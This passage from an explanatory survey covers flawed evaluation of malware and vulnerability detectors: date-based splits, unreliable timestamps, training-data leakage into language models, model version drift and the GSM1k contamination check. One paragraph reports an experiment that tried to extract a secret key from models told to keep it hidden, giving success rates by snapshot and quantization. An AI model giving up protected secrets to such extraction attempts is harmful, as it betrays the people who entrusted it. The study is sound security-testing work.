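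All five detectors tested on the years that the datasets share, 2014 to 2018, did better on APIGraph than on Transcendent. With training on one year and testing on the next, Drebin's AUT averaged 0.88 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent, and the neural network's averaged 0.90 and 0.70. Choosing APIGraph could therefore raise a detector's reported score more than many improvements to the detector would.

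The malware itself differs. In Transcendent, the families that a detector could have seen in 2014 steadily give way to new ones. APIGraph has no clear trend of this kind. Chow and colleagues looked for causes in how the two teams had collected their apps:

| | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|
| Date used | First submission to VirusTotal | Creation date in the app's code |
| Detections needed to count as malware | 15 | 4 |
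| Source of harmless apps | Google Play | Mostly Google Play |
| Source of malware | Mostly VirusShare, a malware repository | Google Play and Chinese app markets |
| Apps from 2014 to 2018 | 241,611 | 259,230 |

They examined five factors: the type of date, the training year, the app markets, the threshold for malware and the size of the dataset.

### The choice of training year

TESSERACT trained on data from 2014 and tested on later data. Its rules don't favour 2014 over 2015 or 2016, but Chow and colleagues found that the choice of training year matters a great deal. They call this effect temporal luck. A training year may happen to contain unusually useful examples, or the following year may happen to bring little that is new.

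The table shows AUT on Transcendent for four detectors trained on one year and tested on the next. MalScan analyses which functions in an app call which others. RAMDA is a neural network that focuses on sensitive functions and permissions.

| Detector | 2014, then 2015 | 2015, then 2016 | 2016, then 2017 | 2017, then 2018 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
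| Neural network | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| RAMDA | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

Every split in this table is a proper time-aware split, but the ranking depends on the training year. MalScan is the best of the four when the training year is 2017 and the worst when it is 2015, 0.33 behind Drebin. On APIGraph, Drebin varies much less, from 0.85 to 0.91, but RAMDA ranges from 0.59 to 0.81.

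As a remedy, Chow and colleagues propose the Average Area Under Time, or A-AUT. The researcher moves the training and test windows forward through the data, computes AUT for each pair, and reports the mean and standard deviation:

A-AUT = (μ, σ), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of AUT₁, …, AUTₖ over k successive splits

For Drebin on Transcendent, the mean is (0.71 + 0.75 + 0.63 + 0.80)/4 ≈ 0.72. By this measure, Drebin ties for first place with HCC, a detector that also learns from the names of malware families. When two detectors have similar means, Chow and colleagues ask researchers to publish the separate AUT values too.

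Reporting several splits is better than reporting one, but four is still few. Drebin leads the neural network by 0.02 on average, which is small next to standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.10, and the network does better in 2018. The splits also overlap, since the apps used to test one version of a detector are then used to train the next. A-AUT can show that a ranking is fragile, but with five years of data it can't do much to settle the ranking.

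Tegegn and Rubin (2026), in *The Illusion of Success*, found the same instability in a separate replication. They gathered 115,558 apps from AndroZoo, dated 2011 to 2023, and another 35,754 malicious ones from VirusShare. They divided these into 18 time-ordered splits, each with two years for training and two for testing, and ran six published detectors. On the AndroZoo splits, F1 ranged from 0.651 to 0.935 depending on the period. Each detector beat the other five on some measure in at least one split. F1 fell by an average of 19.7% when the tests contained 10% malware instead of equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps.

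The detectors also tended to do well or badly on the same splits, although they use very different features. To find out how much those features contribute, Tegegn and Rubin built a deliberately crude classifier that uses only package names, the labels programmers give to groups of code. It performed about as well as the published detectors and sometimes better. Package names can reveal that two apps share code, but a malware author can change them without changing what the program does. A detector can apparently get a respectable F1 on a time-aware split by recognising reused code, and that score is weak evidence of how well it would detect malware whose author has disguised the reuse.

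### Markets, labels and sample size

APIGraph combines harmless apps from Google Play with malware that comes mostly from VirusShare. Arp and colleagues had already shown that such a mixture lets a detector learn where an app came from. Chow and colleagues measured how strong this effect can be, using 30,000 apps from Google Play and 30,000 from other markets. They ignored dates because they had too few apps to divide by period.

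When all the apps came from Google Play, Drebin scored an F1 of 0.776. With harmless apps from Google Play and malware from the other markets, it scored 0.899. Chow and colleagues then swapped the sources in the test set only, so that the malware came from Google Play and the harmless apps from elsewhere. Drebin's score fell to 0.082, and the score of HCC, the best of the five detectors, fell from 0.936 to 0.076, because the detectors had mostly learned to recognise the market.

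Even when a detector's malware and harmless training apps come from the same market, it does not transfer well to other markets. Drebin, trained on Google Play, scored only 0.265 on apps from the other markets. Chow and colleagues therefore want researchers to draw malware and harmless apps from the same market, and to report separate results for each market if they use several.

The labelling threshold may also raise scores, because researchers leave out the doubtful apps below it. In AndroZoo, a threshold of four antivirus products removes more than 56% of the apps that at least one product flagged.

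To test this, Chow and colleagues drew new malware samples that imitated each dataset but used different thresholds. On the APIGraph version, HCC had an AUT of 0.84 with the original threshold of 15, 0.83 with a threshold of 4 and 0.77 with a threshold of 2. The gap was wider in the last 18 months, when the values were 0.84, 0.79 and 0.68, so the strict original threshold had hidden much of the decay. On the Transcendent version, the threshold made no significant difference over the whole period. The 2026 version nevertheless recommends a threshold of 2, the lowest that earlier work had found stable. The 2025 version used 4 for its own new dataset.

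Neither APIGraph's creators nor Transcendent's had explained why they chose their dataset's size. In the 2025 version, Chow and colleagues calculated how many apps each month would need for a margin of error of 1.5% at 99% confidence, if 10% of the apps were malware. They arrived at about 390,000 apps over the five years, including 650 malicious ones a month. APIGraph averages 373 malicious apps a month and Transcendent 439.

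The study does not estimate how much each of the five factors contributes to the gap between the two datasets. If APIGraph's threshold were lowered to 2, HCC would still score 0.77, far above its yearly average of 0.46 on Transcendent, so the threshold cannot explain most of the gap. Taking malware and harmless apps from separate sources seems a more likely cause, because doing so alone raised Drebin's F1 by 0.12 in the market experiment.

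Chow and colleagues also surveyed the datasets in earlier Android studies and found that 95% break at least three of their recommendations. Since several of the recommendations are new, this mostly shows how much of the existing literature should be re-examined. In the 2025 version, they applied their recommendations to 159,839 Google Play apps dated 2021 to 2023. HCC had the best average AUT, 0.59, and Drebin had 0.53. Low scores on time-ordered tests are evidently not limited to apps from the 2010s. The best detector again depended on the training year, with HCC leading in 2022 and MalScan in 2023.

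### What an app's date records

A time-aware split needs a date for every item, and an Android app has several. The creation date, which TESSERACT and Transcendent use, is stored in the app and shows when someone last changed its main code file. The publication date shows when the app reached a store. Services such as AndroZoo and VirusTotal also record when they first received a copy.

An app's creation date and publication date can place it on different sides of a split. Suppose someone writes a malicious app in 2014 and another criminal uploads it to a store in 2017. If the cutoff falls between those years, the app belongs in the training set by creation date and in the test set by publication date. Industry contacts confirmed to Chow and colleagues that old malware keeps circulating for years. A split by creation date therefore tracks how new malware develops, while a split by publication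 date comes closer to what a store has to screen.

Creation dates are also easy for an attacker to change, and Android's development tools have removed them by default since 2016. The apps that Transcendent assigns to 2017 and 2018 presumably still carried a plausible date, so they may not be typical of those years. All the detectors that Chow and colleagues tested did worse on apps from 2017 than on apps from 2018, and some of that difference could come from the dates rather than the malware.

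The result also depends on when a researcher collects the sample, even under the same sampling rules. Chow and colleagues rebuilt the Transcendent malware sample three times from AndroZoo as it stood in May 2025, and three times using only apps that AndroZoo already held in 2019. They kept the period, the labelling rule and the number of malicious apps per month the same. In the 2025 samples, more of the malware from 2017 and 2018 belonged to families already present in 2014, because AndroZoo had continued to add apps with old creation dates after 2019.

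The date on which an outside service received a malicious app is an imperfect substitute for the app's publication date. Chow and colleagues compared the two kinds of date using 430,000 apps that appeared on Google Play from 2021 to 2023. They measured how closely each service's monthly timeline matched the store's, on a scale where 1 means identical. For malware, AndroZoo's dates scored between 0.58 and 0.71 and VirusTotal's between 0.14 and 0.23.

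A constant delay would do little harm because it would preserve the order of the apps. The team therefore also shifted and stretched the timelines to find the best match, then compared the remaining distance with the distance for randomly assigned later dates. For malware from 2023, VirusTotal's dates were no closer to Google Play's than the random dates were, while AndroZoo's were about 10% closer. The 2025 version had recommended AndroZoo's dates, but the 2026 version says that anyone who wants to model a store must use publication dates, with a separate date for each store if an app was in several.

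### Compile dates in Windows programs

Windows programs are often distributed outside an app store, so they have no publication date. The file header contains a compile timestamp, which should show when the program was built, but nothing guarantees that it is accurate. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) compared this timestamp with the date VirusTotal first received the file. They used EMBER2024, a newer dataset in the EMBER series, with about 1.44 million harmless and 1.44 million malicious programs.

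The compile timestamp was 203.5 days earlier than the first submission for the median harmless program, and 3,157.3 days earlier, or more than eight and a half years, for the median malicious one. Some of these gaps may be real, because a program can exist for a long time before anyone submits it, but others must come from wrong timestamps. Raff and Kapoor called a timestamp obviously bad if it was zero, before 1995, in 2030 or later, more than a day after the first submission, or shared to the exact second by at least 1,000 files.

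In the training part of the dataset, 24% of harmless and 45% of malicious programs had an obviously bad timestamp, compared with 33% and 48% in the test part. Raff and Kapoor stress that the problem is about equally common in both classes, but these figures show that it was more common in malicious programs, especially in the training part. Still, bad dates are not limited to malware. In the training part, about 12% of harmless programs carried a date from after their first submission, against 6% of malicious programs.

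Some malware authors forge timestamps by copying the date of a standard Windows program so that their file looks ordinary, and others backdate files to confuse investigators. Legitimate software can also have wrong timestamps. Some developers replace the timestamp with a fixed value so that building the same source code twice produces identical files. Others build on a virtual machine whose clock resets to an old time at each restart.

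A backdated program is the worst case for a time-aware split. If a program from 2024 has a 2010 timestamp, it brings information from the test period into the training set, much as an inexact training cutoff can spoil a post-cutoff holdout. Raff and Kapoor therefore asked whether machine learning could infer when a program really appeared from its other features. They tried models that predict the date itself, the error in the timestamp, or only the order in which files appeared.

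The models that predicted the date directly were off by an average of 149 to 203 days on the test set, far less than the compile timestamp's average error of 6,397 days. However, the dataset was collected over little more than a year, and guessing the middle of that period for every file would have done about as well. The models had also learned the dates of their own training data. Almost every test file was newer than the training files, but the main date model placed fewer than one in ten of them after the end of the training period.

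Sorting the files worked no better. Raff and Kapoor compared the predicted order with the true order using a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what random order would give. On the main test set, the unreliable compile timestamp scored highest, at 0.10, above every trained model. The highest score on any test set was 0.22, on a small set of 605 later files, from a model that had in effect fallen back on the compile timestamp.

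One classifier was good at a narrower task, recognising obviously bad timestamps with an F1 of 0.93 without seeing the timestamp field. A researcher could use it to remove files with impossible dates, but the remaining files would not be a fair sample, and many would still have dates that are wrong in less obvious ways. Only about 30% of the test files had a compile timestamp within 180 days of their first submission.

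Researchers therefore still depend on first-submission dates from outside services to order Windows programs chronologically, and many academics have no access to those services. A first-submission date shows only that a program existed by that day. Raff and Kapoor, who work at the security company CrowdStrike, know of samples that circulated for months or years without reaching any such service.

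## Security research with language models: unknown training data and changing versions

Malware researchers who build on a pretrained language model don't choose all of the training data, which can make a time-aware split impossible. *Trident* (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to write detection rules from samples in BODMAS, a malware dataset published several years before the model's knowledge cutoff. No model with an early enough cutoff was capable of the task. As a check, the researchers had a related model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write rules from 4,307 samples of malware from 2026. These rules caught a comparable share of the malware held back for testing, which suggests that memorised samples did not explain the original result. But the researchers could not obtain new harmless programs, so the check measures recall but not false alarms.

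### How reviewers judged 72 papers

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) looked for problems of this kind in security research that relies on language models. The 15 reviewers included Arp and Quiring, who had led the earlier review of 30 machine learning papers. A keyword search of papers published in 2023 and 2024 at eight leading security and software engineering conferences found more than 1,000 candidates. The team kept 72 after removing those that were off topic or did not depend on a language model.

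Two reviewers independently checked each paper for nine pitfalls. They rated each pitfall as present throughout, partly present, likely present, absent, inapplicable or unclear, and noted whether the paper discussed it. Each pair then discussed its disagreements, and a larger group settled 25 of the 648 ratings. Every paper had at least one pitfall.

Data leakage was present or likely in 47 papers (65%). The reviewers found it throughout 15 papers and in parts of 5 others, and thought it likely in another 27. Only 10 of the 47 discussed it. A typical "likely" case is a public test set that was already online before the cutoff of a model trained on web data. In the review guidelines, "likely" was expected to be the most common rating. The total therefore consists largely of papers in which leakage was plausible, and it does not measure how many scores were too high.

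The reviewers also found leakage hard to judge. Their agreement was only 0.28 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper gives the share of affected papers as 65% in one passage and 57% in another.

The finding about model versions is firmer, with an agreement of 0.69. Fifty-three papers described their models inadequately throughout, and 9 more did so for some of their models. None of these papers discussed the problem. The standard was strict, because one missing detail was enough to fail. A paper failed if it named "GPT-4" without a snapshot, or if it used a downloaded model without stating its quantization, the number of bits used to store each weight.

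### What leaked test items do to a score

Evertz and colleagues measured how leakage affects vulnerability detection, in which a model reads a function and judges whether it contains a security flaw. They fine-tuned CodeT5+, a small model for code, on three public datasets: Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul. They used 60% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing. They then trained more copies of the model with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the test items added to the training data.

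Leaking 20% of the test items raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11, and F1 kept rising in a nearly straight line as more leaked. Plain memorisation would produce such a line. Suppose a model scores 0.5 without leakage and then gets every leaked item right. Leaking a fifth of the test closes roughly a fifth of the gap to a perfect score:

expected gain ≈ 0.20 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10

(This is only approximate, because F1 is not an average over items.)

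The experiment is close to a worst case because the model was trained ten times on each leaked function, together with its correct label. During pretraining, a model may process the same function only once among trillions of words, without a label. Subtracting 0.1 from the published scores of large models is therefore not a valid correction.

### Searching commercial models for memorised data

Evertz and colleagues used PrimeVul, whose functions come from well-known open-source projects, to check whether real models had memorised test data. They tested four hosted models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku) and three smaller ones that they ran on their own machines. For each model, they sampled 100 commits, which are recorded changes to a program's code. They gave the model the project's name, the commit's identifier and the first half of the message describing the change,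 and asked for the whole message. They also asked each model to complete 100 half-finished functions.

No model reproduced a single message or function, even when only 75% of the words had to overlap. In case GPT-3.5 Turbo had learned not to output memorised text, the team fine-tuned it on 1,000 complete commit messages and repeated the test, but it still failed.

This is strong evidence that the models cannot recite PrimeVul. A model able to complete 3% of such messages would fail all 100 with a probability of 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably below 3%. Evertz and colleagues also call it strong evidence that leakage is unlikely, but a model can benefit from text that it cannot recite. For example, it might have been trained on a security notice about a function and retained only that the function was flawed.

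The team also searched the web crawls used for GPT-3 and found no pages from the projects in PrimeVul. This search adds little evidence, because GPT-3 dates from 2020 and model developers also collect code in other ways. For example, the paper's list of disclosed training data includes 159 gigabytes of code from GitHub that OpenAI used to train its Codex model.

*Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of AI agents that filter out false alarms from code scanners, tested whether models had memorised a benchmark's answers rather than its text. The researchers gave three commercial models only the names of test cases from a public Java benchmark and asked which were vulnerable. The models got between 49.8% and 51.6% right, no better than chance, so they had evidently not memorised the answers by file name. Seeing the code itself could still trigger recall, so a further test used five C and C++ projects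 whose flaws and fixes were 10 to 12 months newer than the model's known training cutoff. The agent still reached an F1 of 0.955.

Another approach is to compare scores on items from before and after the cutoff. *JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) contains about 30,600 Java methods, or functions, each dated by when the related flaw was published. Szolnoki and Antal tested hosted models on 200 methods, then recalculated F1 using only those dated after each model's cutoff. GPT-4o rose from 0.488 to 0.528 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.444 to 0.480, while DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.302 to 0.286. If memorised answers had helped much, all three scores should have dropped. But the samples are small, and Szolnoki and Antal suspect that the older flaws are harder, which could mask a benefit from memory.

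*Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) made a similar comparison using 834 code samples from the Linux kernel, half of them vulnerable and half repaired. Counting refusals as errors, eight models averaged 44.3% accuracy on flaws from 2024 or earlier and 44.7% on flaws from 2025. The best model reached 52.1% overall, compared with 50% for guessing.

These models gained nothing from any exposure to the older flaws. But most were small open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for larger ones. The split between old and new flaws is also imprecise. Several of the models have cutoffs in 2022 or 2023, so part of the "old" set is new to them. Zibaeirad and Vieira had to infer Qwen3's cutoff, which they put between late 2024 and early 2025, from its release date and a description of its training data, so its "new" set may not be entirely new.

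### PrimeVul and the part played by time

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PrimeVul to try to repair the test data for vulnerability detectors. The paper found three main faults in the datasets then in use.

Many labels were wrong. Dataset builders usually looked for commits that fixed a security flaw and labelled every function changed in them as vulnerable. Such commits often change other code too, and only about a quarter of the functions marked vulnerable in BigVul, a popular dataset, really were. In addition, 12.7% of BigVul's vulnerable test functions appeared word for word in the training set. The splits were also random, so the repaired version of a function could be in the training set and the older, flawed version in the test set. Functions from the same commit, all repaired in the same way, could also be split between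 the two sets.

For PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues merged four existing datasets and removed exact copies. They kept a "vulnerable" label only if the function was the only one changed in a security fix, or if the description in the US National Vulnerability Database pointed to it. In a manual check, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct. This left 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions. The oldest 80% by commit date became the training set, the next 10% the tuning set, and the newest 10% the test set. Functions from the same commit always stayed in the same set.

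The table shows F1 for five models that the team fine-tuned.

| Model | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 0.649 | 0.058 | 0.197 |
| CodeBERT | 0.629 | 0.045 | 0.209 |
| UniXcoder | 0.655 | 0.019 | 0.214 |
| StarCoder2 | 0.683 | 0.031 | 0.181 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 0.673 | 0.019 | 0.196 |

StarCoder2's drop from 0.683 to 0.031 is the study's best-known result, but part of the drop comes from training on BigVul's bad labels. When trained and tested on PrimeVul, the model scored 0.181, which was the lowest of the five models, although it had scored highest on BigVul.

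It is unclear how much of the remaining fall is due to time, because Ding and colleagues changed the labels, the duplicates and the split at once and did not test PrimeVul with a random split. Vulnerable functions are also rarer in PrimeVul's test set, which lowers F1 by itself.

*VulEval* (2024) comes closer to an answer because it used the same functions and labels for both kinds of split. These are some of its F1 scores:

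| Method | Random split | Split by date |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, fine-tuned | 0.425 | 0.082 |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 0.393 | 0.047 |
| PDBERT, fine-tuned | 0.416 | 0.092 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), prompted only | 0.120 | 0.142 |
| Flawfinder, fixed rules | 0.104 | 0.135 |

Seven fine-tuned models lost 0.32 in F1 on average on the newer code, while ChatGPT and the rule-based scanner, which were not trained on the dataset, improved slightly. A change in the share of vulnerable functions cannot explain the losses. LLaMA-13B was guessing at random, so its precision roughly equals that share. Its precision rose from 2.9% on the random split to 3.9% on the split by date, and a higher share of vulnerable functions should have raised F1 a little.

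Splitting by date alone can thus remove most of a fine-tuned detector's score. The 0.32 reflects drift as well as leakage, though, because the training data in *VulEval* ended in March 2018 and the test data began in July 2022, more than four years later. The figure also does not apply to PrimeVul, where the gap between training and test data may be shorter.

A random split also puts code from the same project in both training and test data, which can raise a detector's score. Szolnoki and Antal separated this effect from that of time by testing on one set of Java methods split in three ways. UniXcoder scored 0.446 on a random split, 0.298 when no project appeared in both training and test data, and 0.171 on a split by date. DeepSeek-Coder, a newer model, scored 0.341, 0.062 and 0.335 on the same three splits. Its score barely fell on newer flaws but dropped by about 80% on unfamiliar projects.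 The effect of time therefore seems to depend a good deal on the model.

Security researchers knew about the problem before they began using language models. *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* (2017) compared random splits with splits by date for predicting which published flaws attackers would exploit. Random splits substantially inflated the scores, and a difference in class ratio could not explain most of the gap.

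Even a correct split by date can leave later knowledge in the labels, as Miller and colleagues found with malware. Paramitha, Feng and Massacci (2025), in *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog*, point out that a vulnerability may not be discovered until years after the code was written. They rebuilt four datasets year by year, using only the labels known at each point, and trained five detectors on them. The detectors did not consistently improve on the following year's data as the training data grew. PrimeVul limits this problem by dating each vulnerable function by its fix, since the developers knew of the flaw by then.

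PrimeVul's split by date is also limited because it applies only to the fine-tuning data. PrimeVul draws on datasets released between 2020 and 2023, and StarCoder2's training data run to September 2023. StarCoder2 may therefore have been pretrained on many of the test functions before Ding and colleagues fine-tuned it on the older functions. Researchers still use PrimeVul. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) compares several detection systems on its pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. If a model has a 2025 or 2026 training cutoff, every function in PrimeVul predates it.

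### One name, several models

Readers of a study also need to know which model produced its results. Evertz and colleagues repeated a published experiment in which a language model flagged hateful posts during events such as the COVID-19 pandemic. The original paper identified the model only as GPT-4. In July 2025, the team ran the method with three GPT-4-family models that OpenAI still offered.

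| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 snapshot | 88.7% | 87.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 preview | 77.2% | 95.5% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 snapshot | 82.5% | 88.1% | 61.5% |

Recall ranges from 41% to 82% on the same posts. The smallest test set that fits these percentages has 416 posts, 156 of them hateful. In a test set of that size, the first model would have missed 28 hateful posts and the second 92, a far larger difference than chance would produce.

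The models seem to distinguish hate from toxicity differently. The 2023 snapshot classified a crude insult aimed at unvaccinated people as hate against a group. GPT-4.1 identified the insult but classified the post as merely toxic because it did not incite violence or hatred. Evertz and colleagues think better prompts could probably reduce the differences. The comparison is also somewhat harsh, since OpenAI gives the three models different names and a careful reader would not treat them as interchangeable. But someone trying to reproduce a paper that specifies only "GPT-4" has to choose one of them.

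A second experiment compared snapshots that do share a name. The team gave each model a secret key, told it not to reveal the key, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 kinds of attack. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time with the November 2023 snapshot and 16.1% with the January 2024 snapshot, so a safety test of the older snapshot would have understated the newer one's vulnerability. The rates for the two GPT-4 snapshots, 9.6% and 8.1%, were too close to tell apart with 1,000 attempts each.

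Models that researchers download and run themselves can also behave differently under the same name, depending on the supplier and the quantization. One supplier's copy of CodeLlama 7B revealed the key in 19% of attempts at full precision, but in 58% to 70% when quantized. With another supplier's copy, the rate was 70% at two bits per weight and below 20% at four bits or more. Evertz and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the exact identifier, means of access and date for a hosted model, and the commit and quantization for a downloaded one.

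### The ChatGPT prime-number dispute

A changed version can also mislead people who know exactly which snapshots they are comparing. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on several tasks. The task that made headlines was to say whether a number was prime. At first, the test consisted of 500 numbers, all prime. GPT-4 got 97.6% right in March and 2.4% in June, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

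A test made only of primes cannot distinguish a model that works out the answer from one that calls every number prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor therefore tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. In AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they reported that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. They thought all four versions were equally bad at the task and only the default guess had changed.

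Chen and colleagues then revised their study, adding 500 composite numbers chosen at random between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's results were as follows.

| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes identified | 488 of 500 | 12 of 500 |
| Composites identified | 352 of 500 | 499 of 500 |
| Overall accuracy | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The March counts combine the original 97.6% accuracy on primes with the revised overall accuracy, assuming the answers on primes stayed the same. If the first test had contained only composites, GPT-4's accuracy would have seemed to rise from 70% to almost 100%.

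The drop from 84.0% to 51.1% on a balanced test counts against the claim that all versions were equally bad, but a simple rule could have produced the March score. About 67% of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those composite and everything else prime would score about 84% on this test. Such a rule could also explain why Narayanan and Kapoor saw so few "composite" answers from the March version, if their numbers included fewer composites with those endings.

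Chen and colleagues found real reasoning in some of the March answers. They read eight chosen at random, judged the logic mostly sound, and found that seven reached the correct conclusion. In another answer, the model chose the right method but wrongly stated that 4,323 is not divisible by 3.

The clearest change was in how GPT-4 responded when the prompt asked it to think step by step. Its average response fell from 638 characters in March to about 4 in June, just enough for the answer itself. When Chen and colleagues removed the request for steps, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June. Most of the March version's lead therefore came from written steps that the June version skipped.

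A second task showed the same pattern. GPT-4 had to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval, which are numbers that eventually reach 1 when repeatedly replaced by the sum of their squared digits. With the step-by-step instruction, its accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without it, accuracy rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%, so the benefit of the instruction shrank from 56.6 percentage points to 3.2.

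GPT-3.5 improved on the prime-number test, from 49.6% to 76.2%, and again it mattered whether the answer came before or after the reasoning. In March it tended to write "No" first and then reason its way to the right conclusion, but only the first answer counted. In June it usually reasoned first.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, what it can do, from its behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. By October, they described the episode as a change in behaviour that called for slightly different prompts, with no evidence of lost capability (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023). The results without step-by-step prompting support this view, but proving that the capability survived would require finding a prompt that brought the June version back to its March scores.

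Accuracy had fallen for a customer whose software kept sending the old prompt, whether or not the models had become less capable. Willison (2023) doubted that they had, but thought the lack of release notes might be the bigger problem, because nobody can build dependable software on a platform that changes without documentation.

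## School mathematics problems and a newly written copy of the test

School arithmetic is useful for detecting memorisation because its answers do not change over time, so a model does not need recent facts to solve new problems. In 2024, the data company Scale AI used it to check for memorisation of GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that OpenAI published in 2021 and that had become a leading test of mathematical reasoning. Scale AI paid people to write a similar test, GSM1k, and kept the problems private. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models scored about the same on both.

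### Matching the new test to the old one

Scale AI could control what its test contained, whereas a post-cutoff holdout is limited to items that happen to appear after a given date. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, gave each annotator three GSM8K problems and asked for a new one with a set number of solution steps. They chose the step counts to match GSM8K and forbade help from language models. A second annotator solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a further audit. The answers to these problems tended to be slightly larger than those in GSM8K, which can make a problem harder for a language model, so the team dropped more problems until the sizes matched closely. The final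 test has 1,205 problems, and the project cost about $180,000.

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the two tests were equally hard. Annotators shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen other annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. Two models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both tests.

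These checks would detect a large difference in difficulty but not a small one. Fourteen people are a small sample, and a timed exercise measures speed as well as accuracy. The older models could solve hardly any of the problems, with GPT-2 XL getting 0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k right.

### Which models lost points

The team tested more than 60 models. The standard prompt contained five solved problems from GSM8K's training set, and a second prompt used solved problems from elsewhere and a slightly different answer format. The table shows accuracy with the standard prompt and the gap, in percentage points, with both. (Some gaps differ by 0.1 from the rounded scores.)

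| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap | Gap with second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0% | 75.5% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.7% | 80.6% | 1.1 | −3.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
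| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did better on GSM8K than on the newly written copy. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern to a lesser extent in Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama.

The consistency within families matters because a single gap is imprecise. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems. For a model that solves about 75% of both tests, the standard error of the gap is

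√[0.75 × 0.25 × (1/1,319 + 1/1,205)] ≈ 0.017

so chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 3.4 points in either direction. Mistral Medium's 3.5 would be weak evidence if its relatives did not show gaps too.

The gap also depends on the prompt. DeepSeek-Math 7B scored 3.1 points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K with the standard prompt, but 6.4 points lower with the second prompt. Its GSM8K score rose from 18.7% with the standard prompt to 76.0% with the second, probably because the automatic scorer had been rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format.

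Even the models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2 got half of GSM1k right, not far below Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

### Harder problems or remembered ones

Zhang and colleagues modelled their study on earlier work in image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for the standard benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Classifiers scored lower on the new images, but their ranking stayed largely the same. If years of tuning to the old images had caused the drop, the most heavily tuned classifiers should have lost the most and fallen in the ranking. Instead, nearly all of them dropped, which suggests that the new test was slightly harder.

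The same reasoning applies to GSM1k. Leaving chance aside, a model's gap has two parts:

gap = m + d

Here m is the number of points the model gains from familiarity with the old test, and d is the number it loses because the new test is harder. We cannot separate m from d using one model's gap, but two models with the same score on the old test should have a similar d, so a difference between their gaps suggests a difference in m. Math-Shepherd and Llama 3 70B both solve about 82% of GSM8K. On GSM1k, Math-Shepherd scores 75.4% and Llama 3 70B scores 80.6%, and the difference is larger with the second prompt.

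When two sets of questions are not matched, even the direction of the score gap between them can mislead. Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, tested 28 models on 30 public and 112 private questions about Australian clinical rules. The models scored lower on the public questions, 68.3% against 72.0%. Publishing a question is unlikely to make it harder for a model, so the public questions were probably harder to begin with, and this could hide a gain from leaked answers. Epstein therefore does not treat the comparison as a test for contamination.

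### Familiarity with the text of GSM8K

If memorisation causes the gap, models with large gaps should also find the text of GSM8K unusually predictable. Zhang and colleagues computed the average log-probability that each model assigned to the test problems:

(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

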